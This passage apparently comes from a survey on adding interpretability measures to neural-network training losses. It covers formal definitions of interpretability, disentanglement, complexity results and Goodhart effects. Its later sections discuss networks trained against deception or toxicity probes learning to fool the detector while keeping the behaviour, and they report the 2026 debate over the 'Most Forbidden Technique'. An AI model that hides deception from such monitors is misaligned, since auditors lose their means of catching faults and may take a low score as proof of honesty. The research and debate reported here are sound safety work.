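Dziugaite and colleagues also point out that a good interpretable model may exist but be computationally hard to find directly. One example is a rule that answers yes if any of three conditions holds, where each condition requires several yes-or-no inputs to have particular values. A person can read such a rule, but no known algorithm finds one efficiently in general. Rewriting the rule as a long list of small requirements that must all hold makes it easy to learn, but with 20 inputs there are up to 64,000 candidate requirements. The longer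 form also needs more data, because the bound on the number of examples grows with the cube of the number of inputs instead of in proportion to it.

This analysis sorts models into two groups, so it fits a strict limit on Ω better than a penalty. It also requires the sorting to be independent of the training examples. ExpO and Di Cecco's penalty both compute Ω from those examples, so the results don't strictly apply to them. Dziugaite and colleagues leave that case as an open problem.

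The case analysis by Dziugaite and colleagues also explains when requiring interpretability should not reduce accuracy. Several different models may be about equally accurate, as Wu and colleagues observed of deep networks. The more such models there are, and the more they differ, the more likely it is that one of them is simple. Dziugaite and colleagues credit Semenova and Rudin with a theoretical tool for identifying problems where this happens, and they cite Rudin's examples of interpretable models that perform as well as any other.

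Choosing the weight λ is much easier if an interpretable network exists whose task loss is close to the lowest achievable. Suppose one network has a task loss of 0.200 and an interpretability penalty Ω of 10, and another has a task loss of 0.201 and an Ω of 2. The second has the lower total loss for any λ above 0.000125, so a small weight is enough to favor it.

Results on tables of measurements often fit this argument. In studies by Hammer and colleagues and by Rachidi and colleagues, logistic regression did about as well as the neural networks. In such cases, the extra error that Bertsimas and colleagues call the price of interpretability can be close to zero. Results on images and text support the argument less. Standard decision trees, weight-sparse transformers and, on retrieval, Sparse CLIP all did worse than ordinary networks, although Guide Labs reports only small drawbacks for its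 language model.

Many accurate models can exist without any of them being simple, and gradient descent may not find a simple one even if it exists. Models that are equally accurate on the available records can also differ in how safe they are to use. A simpler model that matched the pneumonia records equally well might still contain the misleading rule about asthma.

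## Whether one rigorous definition is possible

A well-chosen λ is of little use if Ω measures the wrong thing, and the measures described so far can rank the same models in opposite orders. Small decision trees, for example, score well on path length but badly on local explanations. A single agreed definition of interpretability would settle such conflicts. Several teams have tried to write one, while others think each field needs its own.

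### A separate definition for each field

Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, define an interpretable model as one that obeys constraints, specific to its field, that make the model, its predictions or the data easier for people to understand. They write the training problem as

minimise (1/n) × Σ Loss(f, zᵢ) + C × InterpretabilityPenalty(f), subject to InterpretabilityConstraint(f)

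where f is the model, zᵢ is the i-th of n training examples, and C has the role of λ. This is the combined objective with a hard limit added. Rudin and colleagues leave the penalty and the constraint blank because they expect people in each field to fill them in.

Definitions of interpretability for tables of data usually include sparsity. Doctors and courts use scoring systems, which are lists of points to add up, partly because they are short enough to memorise. Sparsity makes little sense for photographs, since a classifier that used only a few pixels would be no easier to understand. For photographs, researchers prefer networks that compare parts of an image with earlier examples, or whose units each carry one kind of information. Other fields might require a model to obey the laws of physics, or to raise its prediction whenever a particular input rises. Some uses, such as advertising,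 probably need no interpretability.

Rudin and colleagues argue mainly by comparison with measures of performance. Engineers judge models by accuracy, precision, AUC or mean time to failure, depending on the job, and nobody expects these to reduce to one number. Rudin and colleagues think trying to list every interpretability measure would also be futile. In their view, a measure that helps with the problem at hand is worth including even if no single best definition exists. The photograph example supports this most strongly, because it shows that a sensible measure for one kind of data can be useless for another.

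The comparison is imperfect because the formula above provides no way to detect a bad interpretability penalty. Most of these performance measures compare predictions with known outcomes, so a test on new data can expose a bad model. Rudin and colleagues accept that the formula's solutions may not be interpretable enough to use, and that a definition may need several rounds of revision with experts. They suggest choosing C by cross-validation, which means testing on held-out data, or by the user's preferred trade-off. If the held-out test measures only prediction error, it cannot show how much interpretability the user needs, so relying on the user's preference is safer.

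Leaving the definition open also makes it hard to test their best-known claim, that there is no scientific evidence for a general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. They agree that sparsity almost always reduces accuracy somewhat, especially in very small models, but they do not equate sparsity with interpretability. A trade-off found under one definition therefore does not refute the claim, and testing it will remain hard until someone chooses a definition for a particular problem.

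### Improving a simpler model

Dhurandhar, Iyengar and colleagues (2018), in *TIP*, offer a general definition that measures how much an explanation helps whoever receives it. The recipient is the target model, which can be a person or a simple model that people already understand. A procedure passes information to the target model, often from a more complex model, and the target model then tries the task again. The procedure is δ-interpretable if

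error afterwards ≤ δ × error before

A δ near 0 means the information helped greatly, and a δ above 1 means it may have done harm. The target model must remain the same type throughout. A linear formula, for instance, can change its coefficients but can't use information about interactions between features.

A version of the spam filter with rounder numbers can serve as a test case for this and other definitions. Let x₁ be 1 if a message contains a link and x₂ be 1 if it arrived at night, and let the filter flag the message if 2x₁ + x₂ is at least 1.5. Suppose the target model is a clerk who can check only one feature and currently flags every message that arrives at night, with an error rate of 30%. After seeing the filter's weights, she checks for links instead, and her error rate falls to 12%. The explanation is therefore δ-interpretable for δ = 0.4. A second clerk who reads the same weights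 but already checked for links learns nothing new, so for him δ is 1.

Using the definition requires choosing the target model, the task, the error measure, the data and the way of passing on information. But it covers cases that a measure of size would miss. For example, Dhurandhar and colleagues describe a semiconductor engineer who improved his manufacturing process after studying a list of rules. This counts as interpretability under the definition because his results improved.

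The definition also counts some things that few people would call explanation. Its most general form doesn't require a complex model, so giving the target model more training data would qualify if its error fell. The definition rewards any useful teaching, even if the target model doesn't learn how the network works.

In principle, the target model's error after the explanation could serve as Ω. If the target is a person, this error has no gradient. If the target is a small model, computing the gradient would require working out how each change to the network alters the small model after refitting. Dhurandhar and colleagues do the opposite, using a complex model's confidence scores to train a better simple one. In their experiments on handwritten digits, scores from the most complex model did not always produce the best simple model.

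### Matching the steps of two systems

Pan and Zhang (2021), in *The Definitions of Interpretability and Learning of Interpretable Models*, compare how two systems process the same input. System B, such as a network, produces a sequence of visible results on its way to an answer. B is δ-interpretable by system A, such as a person, if A's own sequence contains matching results with

dist(xᵢ⁽ᵃ⁾, xᵢ⁽ᵇ⁾) < δ

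at every step i. Here dist is a measure of distance, and δ is a tolerance, unrelated to the δ of Dhurandhar and colleagues. A may have additional steps that B lacks. The degree of interpretability, u, is the share of inputs on which the condition holds. For systems whose inner steps are hidden, a weaker version compares only the final outputs.

For a message with a link that arrives at night, the spam filter's visible results are the sum, 3, and then the answer, yes. A clerk who gives two points for a link and one for a night arrival gets the same results on all four kinds of message, so the filter is fully interpretable by her, with u = 1. Another clerk flags every message with a link. His answers also match the filter's on all four kinds, because the sum reaches 1.5 only when there is a link, so the filter passes the weaker test with him. It fails the test on steps for any small tolerance,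 because he never computes a 3.

This definition lacks the person's thinking, which someone would have to write down as a sequence of results. Pan and Zhang explain why this isn't feasible. A person might recognise a handwritten 4 from two strokes, from a vertical line and a cross, or at a glance. There may be infinitely many such processes, researchers know little about how they work, and nobody can describe the space of them well enough to search it using gradients.

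Their training method therefore replaces the definition with a user's judgement. It trains one layer of the network at a time and shows the user how each unit responds to sample images. The user approves the units that seem meaningful, the program freezes those, and training continues on the rest. The loss is

prediction loss + 0.8 × sparsity term + 0.1 × correlation term

The sparsity term is the average size of the units' activity. The correlation term discourages new units from copying those the user has already approved. Neither term contains δ, u or any model of a person, so the trainable loss is only loosely connected to the definition.

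On MNIST, the method had the same accuracy as ordinary training, 98.4%. Pan and Zhang also tested the networks on images with small changes designed to cause mistakes. At one strength of attack, accuracy was 71.2% for the ordinary network, 77.7% for a network with only the sparsity term, and 79.1% for their network. The user's choices seemed to matter more on coloured digits, where the accuracies were 8.8%, 19.0% and 32.1% respectively. Resistance to attack is useful, but it doesn't show whether people can understand the network. The evidence for that consists of pictures of what the units respond to, such as lines at different angles.

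### Deriving constraints from what a user can handle

Barbiero and colleagues do not propose one fixed definition. Their Standard Interpretable Model is a procedure for deriving a definition from premises about a particular user, and they compare changing the premises to changing Euclid's postulates, which gives a different geometry. They work through the case of a user with a fixed vocabulary of concepts and limited time to think. For this user, a network has to satisfy three conditions:

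- Its concepts must agree with the user's. If the user judges one apple to be larger than another, the network's score for size must also be higher. Only the order matters, so the scores themselves can differ.
- Its output must depend only on those concepts. Turning an apple upside down doesn't change its size or roundness, so it shouldn't change the prediction "apple" if those are the only concepts.
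- It must combine the concepts in a way the user can follow, such as a linear formula.

Barbiero and colleagues express each condition as a symmetry, a change that should leave some property of the network intact. They turn each symmetry into a measurable violation and add the violations to the loss:

task loss + λ₁ × V₁ + λ₂ × V₂ + λ₃ × V₃

V₁ penalises concept scores that change in the wrong direction. V₂ is 1 − ‖QcᵀQf‖²/k, where Qc holds the unit vectors in the input space along which the concepts change, and Qf holds the k unit vectors along which the output changes. V₂ is 0 if changes in the concepts can account for every change in the output, and 1 if they can account for none. V₃ measures the distance from the permitted type of formula. For linear formulas, it is the size of the second derivative, which is zero for a straight line.

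The three violations can be computed for the spam filter if its features vary continuously and the sum 2x₁ + x₂ is treated as its output. If the user has concepts for both links and night arrivals, and the features match them, all three violations are zero. If the user has a concept only for links, that concept changes along (1, 0) and the output along (0.89, 0.45). The squared dot product of these directions is 0.8, so V₂ is 0.2. Barbiero and colleagues nevertheless list ordinary linear models as satisfying none of the three symmetries, because people who use such models assume without checking that the features are the user's concepts.

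This definition does give a trainable loss, the most direct of the three, but someone still has to supply the vocabulary, the user's ranking of examples for every concept, the type of formula the user can follow, and the weights on the violations. V₂ also depends on the network's slopes, so it requires the extra computation that Hammer and colleagues objected to.

A large vocabulary can also satisfy V₂ too easily. With two input features, any two concepts that change in different directions cover every direction. V₂ is then zero for any network, however complicated, and only V₃ limits what the network does with the concepts. Barbiero and colleagues measured the same kind of violation in the Guide Labs language model, which has about 33,000 named concepts. The violation fell below 0.1 once they included the 500 most active concepts. They accept that 500 is still too many for a person to inspect,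 and when they kept only 16, the predictions got worse.

In a small experiment on V₁, a network trained to match a user's scores had the lowest average error but put the most pairs of examples in the wrong order. Adding V₁ to the loss reduced the number of misordered pairs. In another experiment, applying V₂ at a single input made the output follow the concept near that input, but not across the rest of the input space. Both experiments used artificial data with one or two input dimensions.

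Barbiero and colleagues also claim that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is "an artefact of model design", based partly on experiments with small language models trained on simple stories. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. A model that predicted each word only from its concepts had more than ten times the perplexity of an ordinary model. Adding a side channel closed most of the gap, but it let the output change while the concepts stayed the same, which violates the second condition. With the side channel switched off, their best model satisfied the condition, but its perplexity was about as high as the concept-only model's. The experiment shows that one network can contain an accurate model and an interpretable one, but not that a single model was both.

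Barbiero and colleagues say that interpretability is objective once the premises are fixed, and that the premises depend on the user and the task. They leave open whether their three conditions are enough. Rudin and colleagues could accept all of this, because the premises fill in the blanks in their formula. Barbiero and colleagues' main advance is a method for deriving a penalty from a stated premise, which the earlier formula lacked. A rigorous definition therefore seems possible once the user is specified, and all three general definitions require that step.

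### Different networks that compute the same function

Even with the user specified, Ω can score either the function a network computes or the weights that compute it. The spam filter classifies every message the same way as a filter that flags a message if x₁ is at least 0.5, but the spam filter has two nonzero weights and the other filter has one. Tree regularisation would fit the same one-question tree to both.

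Larger networks allow far more variation. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) shows how to convert any circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates into a network that gives the same answers. A NOT gate becomes a unit that computes max(0, 1 − x), which turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0. Two such units in a row cancel out, so a designer can insert pairs of them wherever a signal is always 0 or 1. This makes the network larger and harder to trace without changing its outputs.

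A measure based only on inputs and outputs must give the same score to all networks that compute the same function, so training on it cannot favour the one with the most readable internals. A measure based on weights can distinguish them, but a bad score may mean only that the network computes a simple function in a clumsy way. This is a drawback when comparing finished networks, but it can help during training, because replacing a clumsy network with a simpler equivalent lowers the interpretability penalty Ω without raising the task loss.

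Restricting the architecture can remove the ambiguity. If the features can take any values and the model must have the form w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, only one pair of weights gives the function 2x₁ + x₂. For such a model, a measure of the weights is also a measure of the function. In ordinary networks with hidden layers, different weights can give the same function.

### Finding hidden factors without labels

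Some measures reward each unit in a network for representing only one thing, and they face a separate obstacle. Suppose two independent factors, the size and brightness of a shape, determine every image in a collection. A network's representation is disentangled if each unit varies with only one of these factors. Labels for size and brightness would make such a representation easy to train, but they are expensive, so many researchers have looked for a loss that needs only the images. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello et al., 2018) proves that no such loss can work for every collection without assumptions about both the model and the data.

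Two factors with a normal distribution show why. Let z₁ be size and z₂ be brightness, each with mean 0 and variance 1. Rotating them by 45 degrees gives two new quantities:

u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2
u₂ = (z₂ − z₁)/√2

u₁ and u₂ each have mean 0 and variance (1 + 1)/2 = 1. Their covariance is (1 − 1)/2 = 0, which makes them independent because they are jointly normal. The pair (u₁, u₂) therefore has the same distribution as (z₁, z₂). Yet the two pairs are entangled with each other. If size rises by 1 and brightness stays the same, u₁ rises by 0.71 and u₂ falls by 0.71.

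Suppose the images could come from either of two processes. The first picks z₁ and z₂ and draws the image from them. The second picks u₁ and u₂, rotates them back to get a size and a brightness, and draws the image from those. Both processes produce the same images equally often. A network whose units follow z₁ and z₂ is disentangled if the images came from the first process and entangled if they came from the second, but we can't tell from the images which process produced them. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) points out that even unlimited data would not help.

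The theorem covers any two or more independent factors with a probability density, whether or not they are normal, although the transformation is usually more complicated than a rotation. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations and their Evaluation* (2020) notes that the proof requires independent factors but expects a similar result for dependent ones.

The two loss terms that Pan and Zhang used cannot distinguish z₁ and z₂ from u₁ and u₂. Whichever pair two units carried, their correlation would be 0 and the average size of each unit's activity would be about 0.80. Any term calculated only from the distribution of the units' values has the same problem. In Pan and Zhang's method, the user's choice of units supplies the missing information.

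Locatello and colleagues also trained a large number of models with existing methods. The random starting point and a method's settings affected the results more than the choice of method did. They found no reliable way to identify the well-disentangled models without labels, so a designer could get a good result by luck and be unable to recognise it.

The theorem doesn't rule out disentanglement in general, because a few labels may be enough to exclude the rotated version. For example, if two images are known to differ only in size, only one unit should change between them in a network that follows z₁ and z₂, while both units change in a network that follows u₁ and u₂.

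Assumptions can also replace labels. Suppose the designer knows that each factor is spread evenly between −1 and 1, and that the only possible confusion is a rotation. After a 45-degree rotation, u₁ can reach its maximum of 1.41 only if both factors are 1, which forces u₂ to be 0. The rotated quantities are no longer independent, so a test for independence would rule out the rotation. Real images may also have structure that leads some networks towards the true factors, as the commentary acknowledges. But how well such a method works depends on whether its assumptions suit the data, and nobody can confirm that from the images alone.

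### Questions that are too hard to compute

An exact definition may also take too long to compute. Barceló and colleagues compare types of model by how hard it is to answer questions about their predictions. One type is more interpretable than another, for a given question, if the question belongs to an easier class of computational problem for the first type. They consider models with yes-or-no inputs and outputs, and four questions. The spam filter's decision to flag a message with a link that arrived at night can illustrate each one:

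- Smallest change: can changing at most k features reverse the decision? For the filter, removing the link is enough, so the answer is yes for k = 1.
- Smallest sufficient reason: can k features settle the decision, whatever the others are? The link alone does, so the answer is again yes for k = 1.
- Checking a reason: does a given set of features settle the decision? The link does, but the night arrival does not.
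- Counting: if some features are fixed, how many of the possible inputs get a yes? With the night arrival fixed and the link open, the answer is one of two.

| Question | Decision trees | Linear classifiers | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest change | Fast | Fast | NP-complete |
| Smallest sufficient reason | NP-complete | Fast | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Checking a reason | Fast | Fast | coNP-complete |
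| Counting | Fast | #P-complete | #P-complete |

"Fast" means that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. A computer can quickly check a proposed solution to an NP-complete problem, but nobody knows a fast way to find one in every case, and most researchers believe none exists. For a coNP-complete problem, a computer can quickly check a counterexample. Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are probably harder still, and #P-complete problems involve counting solutions instead of finding one.

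For a linear classifier, it is easy to work out how changes to the input affect the decision, because each feature contributes separately. To find the smallest change that alters the decision, a program ranks the features by how much they support it and reverses the strongest first. The same questions are hard for neural networks because networks can simulate any circuit, so a known hard problem can be rewritten as a question about a network.

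On these results, networks are never easier than the other two types, which agrees with common opinion. But neither trees nor linear classifiers are easier overall, because linear classifiers are easier when someone wants the shortest sufficient reason and trees are easier when someone wants a count. Barceló and colleagues conclude that their notion depends on the choice of questions, and they don't claim it is definitive. This supports Rudin and colleagues, because even with a fully mathematical definition, someone has to decide what the user wants to know.

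The standard complexity classes cannot separate shallow networks from deep ones, because the questions are already hard for networks with only a few layers. Barceló and colleagues use a finer scale of difficulty and limit the precision of the weights to show that networks with 6 layers are more interpretable than networks with 36 for the question about the smallest change. The result depends on an unproven assumption about that scale, and it does not separate 6 layers from 7. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (2025) and *Additive Models Explained* (2025) later apply the same kind of analysis to groups of models that vote together and to additive models.

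Complexity classes can't serve as Ω because they describe whole types of model, so every network of the same type would get the same score. The answers to the questions could serve as Ω instead. For example, the size of the smallest sufficient reason is a natural measure of how short an explanation can be. But computing it exactly for a network means solving the hardest of the three yes-or-no problems about reasons and changes, and training would have to do that for many inputs at every step. If the usual beliefs about complexity classes are correct, no fast method can solve this problem for all networks.

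The hardness results concern the worst case, so a particular trained network may be much easier to analyze. Questions about changing only a few features are also manageable. With 100 features, a program can try all 5,050 ways to change one or two of them, but there are more than 17 trillion ways to change exactly ten.

A designer can also answer the questions for a simpler model that approximates the network. In tree regularisation this model is a decision tree, and three of the four questions can be answered quickly for it, though the answers hold for the network only where the tree and the network agree.

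Barceló and colleagues show that a fast method can estimate the count for linear classifiers to within any chosen percentage of the true value, but that no such method exists for neural networks under standard assumptions. One can still estimate the share of yes answers to within about one percentage point by running a network on 10,000 random inputs. That is accurate enough for common outcomes, but if the network outputs yes for only one input in a billion, the estimate will almost certainly be zero.

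## What happens to a measure once a network is trained on it

A measure of interpretability can stop tracking human understanding once a network is trained on it. Researchers choose a proxy because it correlates with understanding in existing networks, which were trained without any direct pressure to lower it. Once the proxy is added to the loss as Ω, gradient descent pushes the weights toward lowering it, whether or not the changes make the network easier to understand. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the general observation that a measure becomes less reliable when it becomes a target.

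Suppose two changes to a network would each lower Ω by 3. The first makes the network simpler but raises the task loss by 0.05. The second leaves the network as hard to read as before and doesn't change the task loss. With λ = 0.01, the first change raises the total loss by 0.02, so training selects against it, while the second lowers the total by 0.03. Raising λ doesn't solve the problem, because with λ = 0.02 both changes lower the total loss, but the second still lowers it more.

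### Shrinking an activation without changing the function

A penalty on the size of activations can fall without making a unit any clearer. Suppose a unit multiplies its input by 4, sets negative results to zero, and passes its activation on through an output weight of 0.5. For an input of 1, the activation is 4 and the output is 2. If the two weights change to 0.4 and 5, the activation and the penalty both fall tenfold, but the output is still 2.

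The same trick works for any input x and any positive number c, because

v × max(0, wx) = (v/c) × max(0, cwx)

where w is the input weight and v the output weight. Here c is 0.1. With c = 0.01 the activation would be 0.04, so the penalty can get as close to zero as training likes to push it. This matters in practice because *A Taxonomy of Training-Time Interpretability*, an essay on designing networks to be readable, presents an L1 penalty on activations as the most straightforward interpretability term.

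| Quantity, for an input of 1 | Weights 4 and 0.5 | Weights 0.4 and 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 2 | 2 |
| Activation | 4 | 0.4 |
| Squared activation | 16 | 0.16 |
| Number of nonzero activations | 1 | 1 |
| Sum of squared weights | 16.25 | 25.16 |
| Fall in output when the unit is switched off | 2 | 2 |

Adding a penalty on squared weights limits how far the network shrinks the activation. For this unit, the sum of squares is smallest when both weights are about 1.41, so shrinking the activation much below 1.41 substantially increases the added penalty. The designer then has to balance this penalty against the original one.

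Normalising each unit separately fully prevents a network from lowering the measure by shrinking activations and raising output weights to compensate. One way is to divide the sum of a unit's activations over a set of inputs by the square root of the sum of their squares. A unit with activations of 4, 0, 0 and 0 on four inputs scores 4/4 = 1, and it still scores 1 if the 4 becomes 0.4. A unit with an activation of 2 on all four inputs scores 8/4 = 2. The score therefore depends on how selective the unit is, not on how large its activations are. Normalising over a whole layer would not be enough. Two units with activations of 4 and 3 score 7/5 = 1.4 together, but shrinking only the second to 0.3 and raising its output weight to match lowers the score to about 1.07.

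Rescaling also can't lower a count of nonzero activations, which is 1 in both columns of the table. But the count has no useful gradient, and rescaling can lower a poorly chosen smooth surrogate. If training uses a/(a + 0.1), activations of 4, 0.4 and 0.04 score 0.98, 0.80 and 0.29, although the true count stays the same. The random gates of Louizos and colleagues don't have this weakness, because their penalty depends on the probability that a gate is open, not on the size of the weight it controls.

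### Moving the work elsewhere

A network trained to reduce its number of active units can also do so without becoming easier to interpret. Suppose one unit in a layer of a spam filter is active when a message contains a link (x₁ = 1) and another when the message arrived at night (x₂ = 1). A single unit with the activation s = 2x₁ + x₂ could replace both without losing information, because it takes a different value (0, 1, 2 or 3) for each of the four kinds of message. For a message that contains a link and arrived at night, the number of active units falls from two to one, but a reader now has to learn which value stands for which kind of message.

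The next layer can recover the link feature by computing max(0, s − 1) − max(0, s − 2), which needs two more units. If Ω covers only the first layer, the change improves the score but makes the network as a whole more complicated. If Ω covers both layers, the total for this message is three active units instead of two, so the change no longer improves the score.

Many interpretability loss terms cover only part of a network. Mack and colleagues restrict what the neurons receive but not the attention heads. A concept bottleneck with a side channel can send information around the concepts, and even without a side channel, a unit named after a concept can carry other information about the answer. Barez and colleagues describe an actual case of rescaling, in which neurons are only weakly active but a later step could amplify them. The sparsity limit of Gao and colleagues is harder to get around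 because it applies throughout the network.

A loss term can also cover every part of a network and still reward the wrong thing. *A Taxonomy of Training-Time Interpretability* gives the example of a neuron that responds to exactly one type of token, but an arbitrary type that means nothing to a person. The essay also warns that a network might satisfy a soft penalty on easy inputs and handle difficult ones in whatever way works best for the task. It offers no data for either possibility.

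Experiments on structural terms, which measure a property such as sparsity or size, have had mixed results. In the clearest failure, the coefficient penalty that Hammer and colleagues examined left a network with good predictions and useless explanations. In a milder failure, the smaller circuits of Gao and colleagues generally worked less well with on-off switches. However, people in the user study by Plumb and colleagues did better with a network that had been trained on the accuracy of its explanations. That study compared one trained network with one ordinary one, so it can't show whether people would still have done better under a much stronger penalty. Finding out would require training networks at several penalty strengths and testing people with each.

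### Scores that also reveal bad behaviour

Designers can also add a score to the loss to train better behaviour, rather than to measure how readable the network is. The score can come from a probe, a small classifier that reads the network's internal activity for signs of deception or toxic language.

Failure does more harm when the loss term is a deception probe than when it is a sparsity penalty. A failed sparsity penalty leaves the network somewhat less accurate and no easier to interpret. If training ruins the probe, the auditor loses a tool for finding faults and may take its low score as a sign of honesty.

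*In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (Byrnes, 2026) quotes the field's best-known warnings against training on interpretability measures before giving Byrnes's own view. In 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, argued that training against a detector of bad thoughts produces partly better thoughts and partly bad thoughts that are harder to detect. In 2025 the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz named the practice "The Most Forbidden Technique". He would train only on a system's final output and reserve every method of analysing how the system reached it for detecting misbehaviour.

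Byrnes thinks this is right for language models but describes a possible exception, a system that keeps its beliefs and desires in separate parts. Prediction errors train the beliefs, and reward trains only the desires. An interpretability tool could then read the beliefs and contribute to the reward without pressuring the beliefs to become unreadable. He compares this to compassion, in which believing that a distant friend is suffering affects a person's motivation. He later added, as a correction, that a bad plan the tool misses would still earn more reward and become more common if it turned up by chance. Nobody has yet shown how to separate the two parts in a language model.

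### The argument in 2026

In February 2026, Goodfire, an interpretability company, set out a plan to use model internals in training. Its *Intentionally designing the future of AI* (2026) accepts that simply penalising a probe's score teaches a network to fool the probe. To avoid working against gradient descent, the company wants to break each update into parts with understandable meanings, such as "better at maths" and "talks like a pirate", and choose which parts the network learns. Deleting the pirate direction from the gradient fails because the network learns the behaviour another way, but the company says that other algorithms have worked so far. *Goodfire and training on interpretability* (2026), a forum post, asks whether this still counts as the forbidden technique. Goodfire has a commercial interest in the answer, so independent tests of its claims matter more than usual.

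Nanda (2026), in *It Is Reasonable to Research How to Use Model Internals in Training*, argues that the risk depends on the method and that researchers should measure it. All training applies pressure to some proxy for good behaviour, and he sees no basic reason to allow training on outputs but forbid it on internals. He expects less trouble when the network has an easy, honest way to lower the penalty, because gradient descent tends to take the easiest route. He also expects less trouble from training a model to write tidier code than from training it to be safe. He is most concerned about methods that retrain the probe regularly, say every 100 steps. A new probe may still be able to read a network trained against one frozen probe, but regular retraining pushes the network to become unreadable by any probe of that kind.

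A commenter on Nanda's post replied that it is important to have a detector that is kept out of training. Developers who train on a model's behaviour can still check its written reasoning and then its internal activity, but if they train on the internal activity, they have nothing left to check. The commenter also worried that companies would assume a useful method was harmless until somebody proved otherwise. Nanda answered that internals include many things, and that other tools might work where simple probes had failed. He also doubts that current interpretability tools are good enough to rely on as a final test.

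By July the positions had moved closer. *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden* (2026), by a researcher at Aether, rules out no training signal in advance, but requires keeping some measures unrelated to the signal for validation. On that view, the commenter's objection applies mostly to training on every measure at once. *The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems will probably look like "training on interp"* (2026) goes further and calls training on interpretability measures the most promising path to alignment, though it grants that there are obvious ways to do it badly.

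### Whether the probe goes through the gradient

In some experiments, networks trained against a detector learned to avoid setting it off while keeping the behaviour it was meant to detect, but in others they did not. One likely reason is how the score enters training. If a probe's score is a term in the loss, gradient descent uses the score's gradient to change the network's internal activity in ways that lower it, whereas if the score is part of a reward for whole answers, training uses only its value.

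Suppose one answer earns 1 for the task with a probe score of 0.8, and another earns 0.9 with a probe score of 0.1. With a penalty weight of 0.5, their rewards are 0.60 and 0.85. The average is 0.725, so training makes the first answer less likely and the second more likely. This update does not directly train the network to give the first answer with different internal activity. *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden* cites a proof of this by Taufeeque and colleagues for the standard reward methods, but notes that indirect pressure remains, because any kind of answer that happens to score well becomes more common.

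Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, used a probe in two ways to train a language model with one billion parameters. The direct method minimizes language loss + λ × the probe's estimate of toxicity, with λ = 1 and a frozen probe. In the indirect method, the original model writes five answers to each toxic comment, the probe picks the least and most toxic, and the model is then trained to prefer the least toxic one. For comparison, they repeated the indirect method with a classifier that uses only the text to pick the answers.

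After training, AUC measured how well three kinds of probe could still tell toxic answers from harmless ones: the probes used in training, held-out probes fitted to different data, and new probes fitted to the trained model.

| Training | Toxic answers | AUC, training probes | AUC, held-out probes | AUC, new probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning on toxic comments | 38% | 0.974 | 0.957 | 0.958 |
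| The same, with the probe in the loss | 35% | 0.942 to 0.958 | 0.943 to 0.947 | 0.957 to 0.973 |
| Preferences picked by the text classifier | 11% | not applicable | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| Preferences picked by one probe | 14% | 0.977 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| Preferences picked by ten probes | 15% | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.992 |

With the probe in the loss, the training probes lost a little more accuracy than the held-out ones, and new probes lost almost none. This weakly fits the pattern that Goodhart's law predicts. The behaviour hardly improved, since the difference between 38% and 35% is three answers out of 100. More surprisingly, in the preference experiments the probes lost the most accuracy when training used only the text, so keeping internals out of training does not guarantee that probes will remain accurate. Wehner and Fritz suggest that choosing answers by probe reinforces the distinction that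 the probe detects. They ran each experiment only once and describe the results as noisy.

In a larger test, Goodfire's *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) used probes to reduce false claims by a model with 12 billion parameters. When a probe flags a claim, the model can keep, retract or correct it, and other probes grade any retraction or correction to produce a reward. These reward probes run on a frozen copy of the original model, so changes in the trained model's internal activity can't directly affect the score. The method multiplies the reward by a separate rating of whether the answer is readable and on topic, which discourages strange text that happens to score well on the probes.

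The full system produced 58% fewer false claims, according to a grader with web search. Only 10 percentage points of that reduction came from the model making fewer false claims unaided, and the rest came from the corrections and their effect on later text. The trained model made 63.4 checkable claims per answer and the original made 63.6, so the reduction did not come from saying less. The reward probes picked good corrections about equally well when they read the trained model instead of the frozen copy, although this comparison used a single run. Prasad and colleagues acknowledge that more training might change this result.

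The two studies support Nanda's view that the risk varies with the method. But both concern faults that someone can check without looking inside the network, by reading an answer for toxicity or searching the web for a fact. Deception is harder to check this way because an answer that deceives well looks like an honest one. A team that trained against a deception probe would have much less to compare the probe with, and the fear of losing the tool is strongest in this case.

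### Checking a measure after training

The simplest safeguard is to train on one measure and test with another that fails in different ways. In the rescaling example, a designer who trained on the size of the activation and tested with its square would see the square fall from 16 to 0.16 and wrongly conclude that the unit was simpler. Counting the nonzero activations would reveal the mistake, because the count would stay at 1. The held-out probes of Wehner and Fritz are only partly independent, because they have the same form as the training probes and read the same layer.

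Goodfire proposes using fast measures during training, where they must run at every step, and slower, more thorough ones for a test before release. The company concedes that many interpretability tools share assumptions about how networks store information, which limits how independent a second tool can be. A held-out measure also becomes less reliable with repeated use. If a team trains 20 networks and keeps the one with the best held-out score, it has begun to select for that measure too, so it needs another that it uses only once.

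Tests with people are practical at the end of training. They have to use the trained network, because earlier results, such as the match between the machine interpretability score and human performance, may not hold for it. They should also test people on the task that matters, such as spotting a dangerous rule.

Interventions test whether an explanation describes what the network does. The researcher changes a unit and checks whether the output changes as the explanation predicts. As Prasad and colleagues argue, such a change is evidence that the network uses the information, while a probe's accuracy alone is not. In the rescaling example, switching the unit off lowers the output from 2 to 0, as it did before training, so its activation of 0.4 doesn't mean that it has become unimportant.
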